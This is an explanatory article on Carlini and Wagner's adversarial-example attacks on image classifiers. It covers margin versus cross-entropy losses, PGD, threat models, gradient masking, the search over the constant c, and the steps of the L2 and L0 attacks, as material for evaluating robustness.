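# Carlini and Wagner's attacks and the margin loss in projected gradient descent attacks on neural networks

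## Background: adversarial examples and the two ways to pose an attack

The Carlini–Wagner attacks are three algorithms that find adversarial examples for neural networks. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) proposed that designers who believe their network resists small changes should at least test it against these attacks. Earlier attacks commonly optimised cross-entropy, the loss also used to train the network, whereas Carlini and Wagner used differences between the network's raw class scores.

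Other researchers soon used the same kind of loss in projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps within a fixed neighbourhood of the original image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) listed this combination in its results as "CW", and many later papers do the same. "CW" can therefore refer to two different procedures, which test different properties of a network.

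### Scores, probabilities and loss

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and computes one number for each class. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which are all positive and add up to one. The cross-entropy loss for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class, $-\log p_y$. During training an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

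Suppose a network chooses between cat, dog and bird, and the image shows a cat. The table gives invented logits for the original and for two altered copies.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | cat |
| Copy A | 1.4, 1.6, 0.0 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| Copy B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.03 | cat |

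Both alterations raise the cross-entropy, and copy B's raises it more, but only copy A is an adversarial example. In copy B, the cat class has lost probability to two other classes, but it is still more probable than either. This cannot happen with two classes, because the label is wrong whenever the true class has less than half the probability. The margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is −1.0, 0.2 and −0.1 for the three rows, so it is positive only where the label is wrong. The example shows that the two losses can disagree, but not that they often do.

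### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

The usual assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, which means they know the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, and can therefore compute how each output changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see some form of output. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A network that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box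 one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, and on some datasets they are also more informative. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include several breeds of sled dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing one breed to another, which shows little. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks, and reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target for each image. They regarded an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest success.

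Capabilities come down to a measure of distance between the original image and the altered one. Three are common:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, or eight steps of an 8-bit image, the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.031, the $L_0$ distance is 1,024 pixels and the $L_2$ distance is 1.74. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, the $L_\infty$ distance is 1, the $L_0$ distance is 1 pixel and the $L_2$ distance is 1.73. The two changes are nearly equal in $L_2$ but differ greatly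 in the other two measures. The $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, contains the first change but not the second.

None of these distances matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner took no position on which is best. Carlini and colleagues call all such limits highly restrictive compared with what real attackers can do, but defend them by arguing that a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The radius has to stay small because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

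### The smallest change, or any success within a budget

Write $\delta$ for the change to the image and $y$ for the true label. An attacker can look for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Or the attacker can fix a budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and do as much damage as possible inside it:

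$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $L$ is some loss that grows as the classifier gets worse. The original Carlini–Wagner attacks address the smallest-change problem, and PGD addresses the fixed-budget problem. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, call the two families MinNorm and FixedBudget. Researchers usually report the mean or median distance for the former and the success rate at a given $\varepsilon$ for the latter, so the published numbers do not compare directly.

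Still, an attack designed for one problem can be used to solve the other. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images still classified correctly after the attack. If an attacker has the smallest change for every test image, this is the share of images whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. For example, four images with distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 give a robust accuracy of 50% at $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$. Repeating the count for every $\varepsilon$ gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget. An attacker can also run a fixed-budget attack at several values of $\varepsilon$ to search for the smallest one that succeeds. When Cinà and colleagues did this for $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, fixed-budget methods took the top four places.

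Ranking defences at a single budget can mislead, because a network that ranks high at small budgets can rank low at large ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied $\varepsilon$ away from the usual reference value and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the $L_2$ ranking.

Both problems include the condition that another class has the largest logit. This condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient to follow. The attacker needs a smooth substitute for it, and cross-entropy was the obvious candidate because it was already the standard loss for training classifiers.

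### Attacks before Carlini and Wagner

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the smallest-change problem in its targeted form, with a chosen label $l$, and replaced the condition on the label by a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n.$$

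Here $r$ is the change, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily its size is weighted relative to getting the label $l$. For a given $c$, they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients, and then checked whether the network gave the label $l$. They searched over $c$ to find the smallest change that succeeded. They write of finding the minimum $c$, but because $c$ multiplies the size term, the smallest change goes with the largest $c$ that still succeeds. This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, but neural networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation.

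It was good enough to be startling. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and brought its accuracy on the training images to zero with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1 caused the same network no errors at all, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. (Their distortion is a root mean square over 784 pixels, so 0.058 corresponds to an $L_2$ distance of about 1.6.)

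The L-BFGS attack was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper method by way of an argument about linear functions. Let a score be a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The $L_\infty$ distance stays at $\varepsilon$ however many pixels there are, while the effect grows with their number. If the gap between the dog and cat logits in the table were linear in 3,072 values with $m = 0.02$, a shift of 8/255 would move it by about 1.9, and the cat's lead is only 1. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that real networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and took a single step along the sign of the loss gradient:

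$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient computation and changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\varepsilon$. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network an error rate of 89.4%. The step is exactly the worst change in the ball for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the gradient at one point.

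Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single leap by many short steps, and recomputed the gradient before each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big\}.$$

Clipping keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range. On the 0–255 scale, they used a step size $\alpha$ of 1 and $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, or 10 steps for $\varepsilon = 8$. They also gave a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On ImageNet, the untargeted iterated method beat the single-step method for $\varepsilon$ below 48. The PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard is this untargeted method with a random starting point added.

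### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, using perturbations inside the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Only the attacker's effort changed between the three attacks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Each accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and 45.8% is the tightest of the three. Similarly, the distance that a smallest-change attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. Lower bounds require a mathematical proof about the network, which is much harder to get.

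Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works. A developer who tunes a defence against a weak attack can also make it worse without noticing. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe accuracy under a particular attack as a surrogate for the real risk, and warn that a model may improve only on the surrogate. With attacks that use no gradients, they cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

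This happens most often through gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave that name to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, say more precisely that the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples, although those examples still exist.

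The table's first row illustrates this. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 changes the row to 200, 100, 0. The order of the classes stays the same for every image, so every adversarial example is still adversarial. But the dog's probability is now about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, the cat's rounds to 1, and the cross-entropy rounds to 0, which leaves an attacker no usable gradient. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to break, hinders gradient-based attacks in the same way.

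An attacker can often get around masked gradients by training a separate network to imitate the defended one and attacking the imitation. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a network trained with fast-gradient-sign examples of size 0.15. At an attack size of 0.3, examples computed on the network itself succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 39% for examples computed on the imitation. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so the 10% rate reflected a failure of the search. Athalye and colleagues list better results without full access among the warning signs of masking, along with single-step attacks that beat iterated ones and attacks that fail even with no limit on the size of the change. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied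 on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one in part.

The same problem appeared in a later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", proposed in 2024, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on 100 CIFAR-10 images, it kept 61.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of four attacks. PGD with 500 steps brought that to 54.0%. Computing the attack on a copy with a simpler rule for combining the layers brought it to 32.6%, and averaging gradients over the defence's random choices brought it to 27.5%. In the corrected version of their paper, the final drop, to 11.3%, came from more steps, more averaging and a switch from cross-entropy to Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss, a margin loss that goes flat once the attack has succeeded by enough. They made those three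 changes together, so the result does not isolate the loss's contribution. An earlier version had reported wrong results because a bug let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size, and an attack gives a valid bound only if its examples lie inside the ball.

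## How Carlini and Wagner chose their objective function

Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the condition that the network output the target label with a cross-entropy penalty. Carlini and Wagner also used a penalty, but they chose its function by experiment. They ran the same search with each of seven candidates and measured the size of the resulting changes to the input.

Their problem is the smallest-change problem in its targeted form, in which the network's label $C(x+\delta)$ has to be a chosen class $t$. As a substitute for that condition, they look for a function $f$ of the altered image $x' = x+\delta$ that varies with the pixels and satisfies

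$$C(x') = t \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(x') \le 0.$$

Replacing the condition on the label by $f \le 0$ leaves the problem unchanged. It is still a constraint, though, so they move $f$ into the quantity that the attacker minimises:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the original and the altered image. Unlike the constant in the L-BFGS attack, the constant $c > 0$ multiplies the loss, so increasing $c$ favours success over a small change.

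### The seven candidates

The table lists the objectives as they appear in the revised version of Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but with $p_i$ for probabilities and $z_i$ for logits. The notation $(e)^+$ means the larger of $e$ and 0, and $\mathrm{softplus}(e) = \log(1+\exp(e))$ is a smooth approximation of the same function.

| Objective | Formula as printed | Computed from |
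|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, cross-entropy | $-\mathrm{loss}_t + 1$ | probabilities |
| $f_2$, hinge | $(\max_{i \ne t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | probabilities |
| $f_3$, soft hinge | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | probabilities |
| $f_4$, shortfall from one half | $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | probabilities |
| $f_5$, logarithm | $-\log(2p_t - 2)$ | probabilities |
| $f_6$, hinge | $(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | logits |
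| $f_7$, soft hinge | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | logits |

Carlini and Wagner based their attacks on the sixth function, the hinge on logits. Its first term, $\max_{i \ne t} z_i$, is the largest logit among the classes other than the target, which at the start is normally that of the true class. Subtracting $z_t$ gives the amount by which the target's logit is lower. In the earlier cat, dog and bird example, the original image has logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, so the objective for the target "dog" is 1.0. For copy B, where the cat's logit is 1.0 and the dog's is 0.9, it is 0.1. For copy A, which the network already labels "dog", the difference is −0.2, which the hinge raises to 0.

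While the target's logit is below the largest other logit, minimising $f_6$ raises the target's logit and lowers that other one, and the remaining logits have no effect. Once the target's logit is the largest, $f_6$ is flat and only the distance term has a gradient, which pulls the image back towards the original. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as the benefit of the margin loss over cross-entropy. In the untargeted version, which the attacker also minimises, the difference inside the hinge is the true logit minus the largest wrong logit. This difference is the margin loss with its sign reversed.

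### Two slips in the printed formulas

The formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ cannot be right as printed. The cross-entropy for class $t$ is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of $t$, so $f_1$ equals $\log p_t + 1$. This gets smaller as the target becomes less probable, so minimising it would push the image away from $t$. $f_5$ takes the logarithm of $2p_t - 2$, which is undefined because $p_t$ is at most 1 and $2p_t - 2$ is therefore never positive.

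The slips probably date from a revision. Carlini and Wagner first wrote the list for an untargeted attack, with $s$ for the true class. In that version $f_1$ was $-\mathrm{loss}_s + 1$, which has the right sign because the attacker wants to make the true class less probable. When they rewrote the list for targeted attacks, they seem to have changed $s$ to $t$ without changing the sign. The revised text still explains $s$, which no longer appears in the seven formulas. The first version of $f_5$ was $-\log(2 - 2p_s)$. Replacing $p_s$ with $1 - p_t$ gives $-\log(2p_t)$, which is presumably what they intended.

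Even with these corrections, some candidates don't satisfy the "if and only if" rule. The corrected $f_5$ and $f_4$ reach zero only when the target has at least half the probability. Copy A is labeled "dog" with slightly less than that, so both functions are still positive even though the attack has succeeded. The untargeted $f_1$ can be zero or negative when the attack has failed. This happens once the true class has a probability below $1/e$, about 0.37, and copy B is still labeled "cat" with a probability of 0.36. The two hinges and the two soft hinges satisfy the rule except when there are ties.

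### Choosing the constant c

A one-dimensional example shows what $c$ does. Suppose the target trails by $m$ logits and each unit of distance closes the gap by $g$, so that a change of size $d$ leaves $f_6$ at $(m - gd)^+$. With squared distance, the attacker minimises

$$d^2 + c\,(m - gd)^+.$$

While another class scores higher than the target, the slope of this sum is $2d - cg$, so descent stops at $d = cg/2$ unless it first reaches the decision boundary at $d = m/g$. It reaches the boundary only if $c \ge 2m/g^2$. For every larger $c$, the minimum stays at the boundary, because the hinge is flat beyond it and more distance only increases the sum. With $m = 1$ and $g = 2$, the boundary is at $d = 0.5$ and $c$ must be at least 0.5 to reach it. If $c$ is 0.2, descent stops short of the boundary, at $d = 0.2$.

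Making $c$ very large, as this suggests, can lead gradient descent to an adversarial example much further from the original image than necessary. Real images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy, so they follow the direction in which $f$ falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. This can happen even with the three objectives that have a hard cut-off at zero, for which Carlini and Wagner note in their first version that the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one when $c$ grows without limit.

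Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend the smallest $c$ whose solution succeeds. In their test of the logit hinge on MNIST, values of $c$ below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but changed the image more. The smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best found at any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Finding that value takes a search for each image. The code for the $L_2$ attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), starts $c$ at 0.001 and multiplies it by ten after each failed round. After the first success, the program bisects between the largest $c$ that failed and the smallest that worked. For an image that needs a $c$ of at least 0.5, the nine default rounds would try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.438, 0.494 and 0.522. Each round restarts from the original image, and the program keeps the closest adversarial example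 from any step of any round.

No single value of $c$ would work for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST with nine search rounds and recorded the best $c$ for each image. The values ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. They were often higher for a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training.

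### The comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared the objectives on 1,000 random MNIST instances. Each attack used 20 rounds of binary search on $c$, with 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes, in each round. They tested each objective with three ways of keeping the pixels in the valid range. The table below shows the results for the one they adopted, which writes each pixel as a tanh function of an unrestricted variable. Each cell gives the mean $L_2$ distance of the successful attacks and the share of attacks that succeeded.

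| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$, hinge on probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$, soft hinge on probabilities | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$, shortfall from one half | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $f_5$, logarithm | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
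| $f_6$, hinge on logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$, soft hinge on logits | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The objective labelled cross-entropy always succeeded, but its changes were about 25% larger than the logit hinge's for a random target. The three objectives built on plain probabilities failed about half the time.

Their mean distances are not comparable with the others, because they cover only the successful attacks. For a random target, the soft hinge on probabilities has the same mean as the logit hinge, 3.47, but its mean covers only 44% of the instances, presumably the easier ones. The effect is clearest for $f_2$, whose mean distance falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the target gets harder, because the attack fails on the difficult images and they drop out of the average.

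Carlini and Wagner say that cross-entropy performed worst and that the best and worst objectives differed in quality by a factor of three. Their table does not support the first claim, since cross-entropy never failed and three other objectives often did. A factor of three appears only if the objectives that often failed are included. Among the four that always succeeded, the largest ratio between objectives in any column is about 1.35, including the columns for the other two pixel encodings.

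The logit hinge's lead over $f_5$ and $f_7$ is small, at 3% and 2% for a random target. The revised table has no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether such small differences are meaningful. However, the logit hinge has the smallest mean of the four reliable objectives in eight of the nine combinations of target and encoding. Carlini and Wagner also report the same ordering on CIFAR-10, but do not give the numbers.

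The two logarithmic rows also have oddly different scores. With its sign corrected, $f_1$ is $-\log p_t$ plus a constant, and so is the corrected $f_5$, which is $-\log p_t - \log 2$. Constants do not affect gradients, so the two should have scored nearly the same, yet one has a mean of 4.35 and the other 3.58. At least one of the losses that Carlini and Wagner ran must have differed from these formulas.

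### Why one constant suits the logit hinge

Carlini and Wagner explain the ranking by how the two terms of the sum change during the search. A fixed $c$ works only if distance and loss keep roughly the same relative weight throughout. To check this, they measured the target's logit along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. A correlation that high still allows some curvature, and the adversarial examples came from their own attack, so the logit might be less linear along other paths. If the logit rises roughly linearly, the probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary.

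An attack on such a curve has trouble starting. If the penalty is plain distance, a small step pays off only when $c$ times the gradient of $f$ exceeds 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the average gradient of $f_1$ as about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. So $c$ has to be about a million before the image moves at all, although a $c$ of 2 would be enough at the end. By then the loss outweighs the distance by a factor of about half a million, and descent is as greedy as it can be. When they let $c$ range from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average value for $f_4$ was $10^6$. (With squared distance any $c$ starts some movement, but in the one-dimensional example it stops at $cg/2$, which is almost nothing when $g$ is tiny.)

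The formulas give the same pattern when there are only two classes. Let $m$ be the true class's logit minus the target's, so that the target's probability is $p_t = 1/(1+e^m)$. The table shows how fast four objectives fall as $m$ decreases. The last row gives the rates just before the label changes.

| Lead $m$ | $f_6$, logit hinge | $-\log p_t$, corrected $f_5$ | $0.5 - p_t$, $f_4$ | $\log p_s$, first version of $f_1$ |
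|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000009 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The logit hinge keeps the same slope until the target class wins. The logarithm of the target's probability loses only half its slope by then, because the logarithm largely undoes the exponential in the softmax. With two classes, $-\log(2p_t)$ equals $\log(1+e^m) - \log 2$, which is the soft hinge on logits. So $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ are closely related, and unsurprisingly they scored within a few percent of each other. A good objective keeps changing as the logits change, whereas the hinges on plain probabilities can stay nearly flat.

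The last column rises from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-1}$, which matches the gradients that Carlini and Wagner report for $f_1$. Targeted cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, is instead steepest at the original image. The loss behind the $f_1$ row was therefore probably closer to the untargeted version, which lowers the true class's probability. This affects the comparison with earlier work, because the L-BFGS attack used a loss for the target class. If $f_5$ stands for that loss, the logit hinge improved on it by about 3% on this network.

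The untargeted form of cross-entropy has a second weakness, which was the only explanation Carlini and Wagner gave in the first version of their paper. The logarithm of the true class's probability has no lower limit, so after the label has changed, the attacker can keep lowering the sum by moving further from the original input. The search then returns very distant adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with very high confidence. In that version's untargeted comparison, also with the tanh encoding, the mean distance was 2.03 for cross-entropy and 1.11 for the logit hinge, a much wider gap than in the targeted comparison.

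A later test showed that the untargeted loss can also fail outright. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports results for the $L_2$ attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one without. With the logit hinge as the objective, the attack succeeded on every image. With one minus the cross-entropy, which is the first version's $f_1$, its success rate fell to 93.4% on the network with weight decay and 88.6% on the one without. The images on which it failed had a cross-entropy of zero to within the computer's precision, so no choice of $c$ could have helped.

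### Attacks without a fixed constant

Other researchers have since tried to remove the search on $c$, which accounts for much of the attack's computation. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps a penalty but updates its estimate of the right weight during a single run, using a standard technique from constrained optimisation.

Rony and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their attack keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original, and makes the next sphere slightly smaller if the current image is adversarial and slightly larger if it isn't. They went back to cross-entropy, although they had noted the same drawbacks as Carlini and Wagner. The loss has no upper limit, and on a confident network it starts very low and then grows by several orders of magnitude. The missing upper limit does no harm in their attack because there is no distance term for the loss to outweigh.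 To deal with the changing size of the gradient, they rescaled it to length one before every step.

In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, this method found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack and took under 10 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two attacks made changes of comparable size. Cross-entropy can therefore lead to adversarial examples very close to the original images, which suggests that it did poorly under a fixed $c$ mostly because of the size of its gradient and less because of the direction. Rescaling does not help when the gradient has rounded to exactly zero, because a zero gradient has no direction.

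## The L2, L0 and L-infinity attacks step by step

Carlini and Wagner built three attacks that use the logit hinge, one for each common distance. The $L_0$ attack runs the basic $L_2$ attack many times, and the $L_\infty$ attack uses the same hinge with a different distance term.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel value of the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. The L-BFGS optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used can enforce such bounds itself, but most forms of gradient descent cannot. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing them.

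Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel value to the allowed range. This works poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because each step depends partly on earlier steps, and clipping has changed where those steps left the image.

Clipped descent does not constrain the values themselves and clips them only inside the loss, which becomes $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. Values of 1.2 and 1.3 both count as 1, so the loss is flat there and its gradient does not indicate that a value of 0.8 would be better.

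The third way is a change of variables. The attacker optimises an unrestricted number $w$ for each pixel value and computes the value from it:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a valid pixel. For example, $w = 0$ gives 0.5, $w = 1$ gives 0.88 and $w = 3$ gives 0.998. The slope is $2x'(1-x')$, which is 0.5 at mid-grey and 0.02 at a pixel value of 0.01. Nearly black and nearly white pixels therefore change slowly as $w$ changes but, unlike with clipping, their gradient never becomes exactly zero. A perfectly black or white pixel would need an infinite $w$, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than one half.

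Their measurements only partly support this choice. With the logit hinge and a random target on MNIST, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipping and 3.41 with projection. Tanh clearly beat clipping, but projection did slightly better than tanh, both here and for the hardest target. The main advantage of tanh is that it works with any optimiser.

### The L2 attack

With this encoding, the attack on an image $x$ with target class $t$ solves

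$$\min_w \; \|x'(w) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'(w)), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The steps are:

1. Set $w$ so that $x'(w)$ reproduces the original image, and choose a small $c$.
2. Run Adam on $w$, and keep the closest image that the network labels $t$.
3. Search for the smallest $c$ that succeeds, running Adam again for each new value.
4. Repeat the descent from several random points near the original, and keep the best result.
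5. Round the pixel values to whole numbers on the 0–255 scale.

Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. The three optimisers found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. It came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

Step 4 uses random starts because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. The attack draws the starting points uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. As the attack finds closer examples, the ball shrinks and the search concentrates on the region where any better one must lie.

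### The confidence parameter

The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets where the hinge goes flat. With $\kappa = 0$, the value in most of Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the hinge goes flat as soon as the target has the largest logit, so the adversarial example lies almost on the decision boundary. With a larger $\kappa$, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$.

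In copy A of the cat, dog and bird example, "dog" leads by 0.2 logits. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack has finished, but with $\kappa = 1$ the loss is −0.2 and can still fall to −1. The extra lead requires a larger distance. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the gap is $m = 1$ logit and each unit of distance gains $g = 2$ logits, the hinge goes flat at a distance of $(m+\kappa)/g$, so raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 doubles the distance from 0.5 to 1.

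When only two classes have non-negligible probability, a lead of $\kappa$ gives the target a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$, which is 50% for $\kappa = 0$ and 99.3% for $\kappa = 5$. Because $\kappa$ is measured in logits, its effect depends on the scale of the network's logits. A lead of 5 is large when the logits are around 2 but trivial when they are in the hundreds. Carlini and Wagner added the parameter to produce high-confidence adversarial examples, which are more likely to also fool a second network.

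### Rounding to whole pixel values

An image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the attack works with continuous values. Earlier researchers mostly ignored this difference. It hardly matters for the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which changes each value by about 25 steps on that scale.

The $L_2$ attack makes much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10 with a random target, its average change is 0.33, or 1.5 steps per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values. For the easiest target it is 0.17, or 0.8 steps. Rounding can shift a value by up to half a step, so it can undo a successful attack. When it does, Carlini and Wagner search the neighbouring whole-number images greedily, changing one pixel value at a time, and they report that this search never failed. They measure all their success rates on images after rounding.

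### The L0 attack

The $L_0$ distance, a count of pixels, jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead use the $L_2$ attack to find out which pixels they can do without:

1. Run the $L_2$ attack, letting it change only the pixels in an allowed set, which at first contains every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the objective at the resulting adversarial example $x + \delta$.
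3. Score each pixel by $g_i \cdot \delta_i$, its gradient times its change.
4. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and go back to step 1.
5. Stop when the $L_2$ attack fails, and return the last success.

The score estimates how much of the fall in the objective came from each pixel. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.1 and has a gradient of size 2, while another has changed by 0.6 and has a gradient of size 0.05. The first contributes about 0.2 and the second only 0.03, so the attack freezes the second even though it has changed more. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels. (Their formula picks the smallest signed product. Useful pixels have negative products, because they lower the objective, so the formula must refer to the product's size.)

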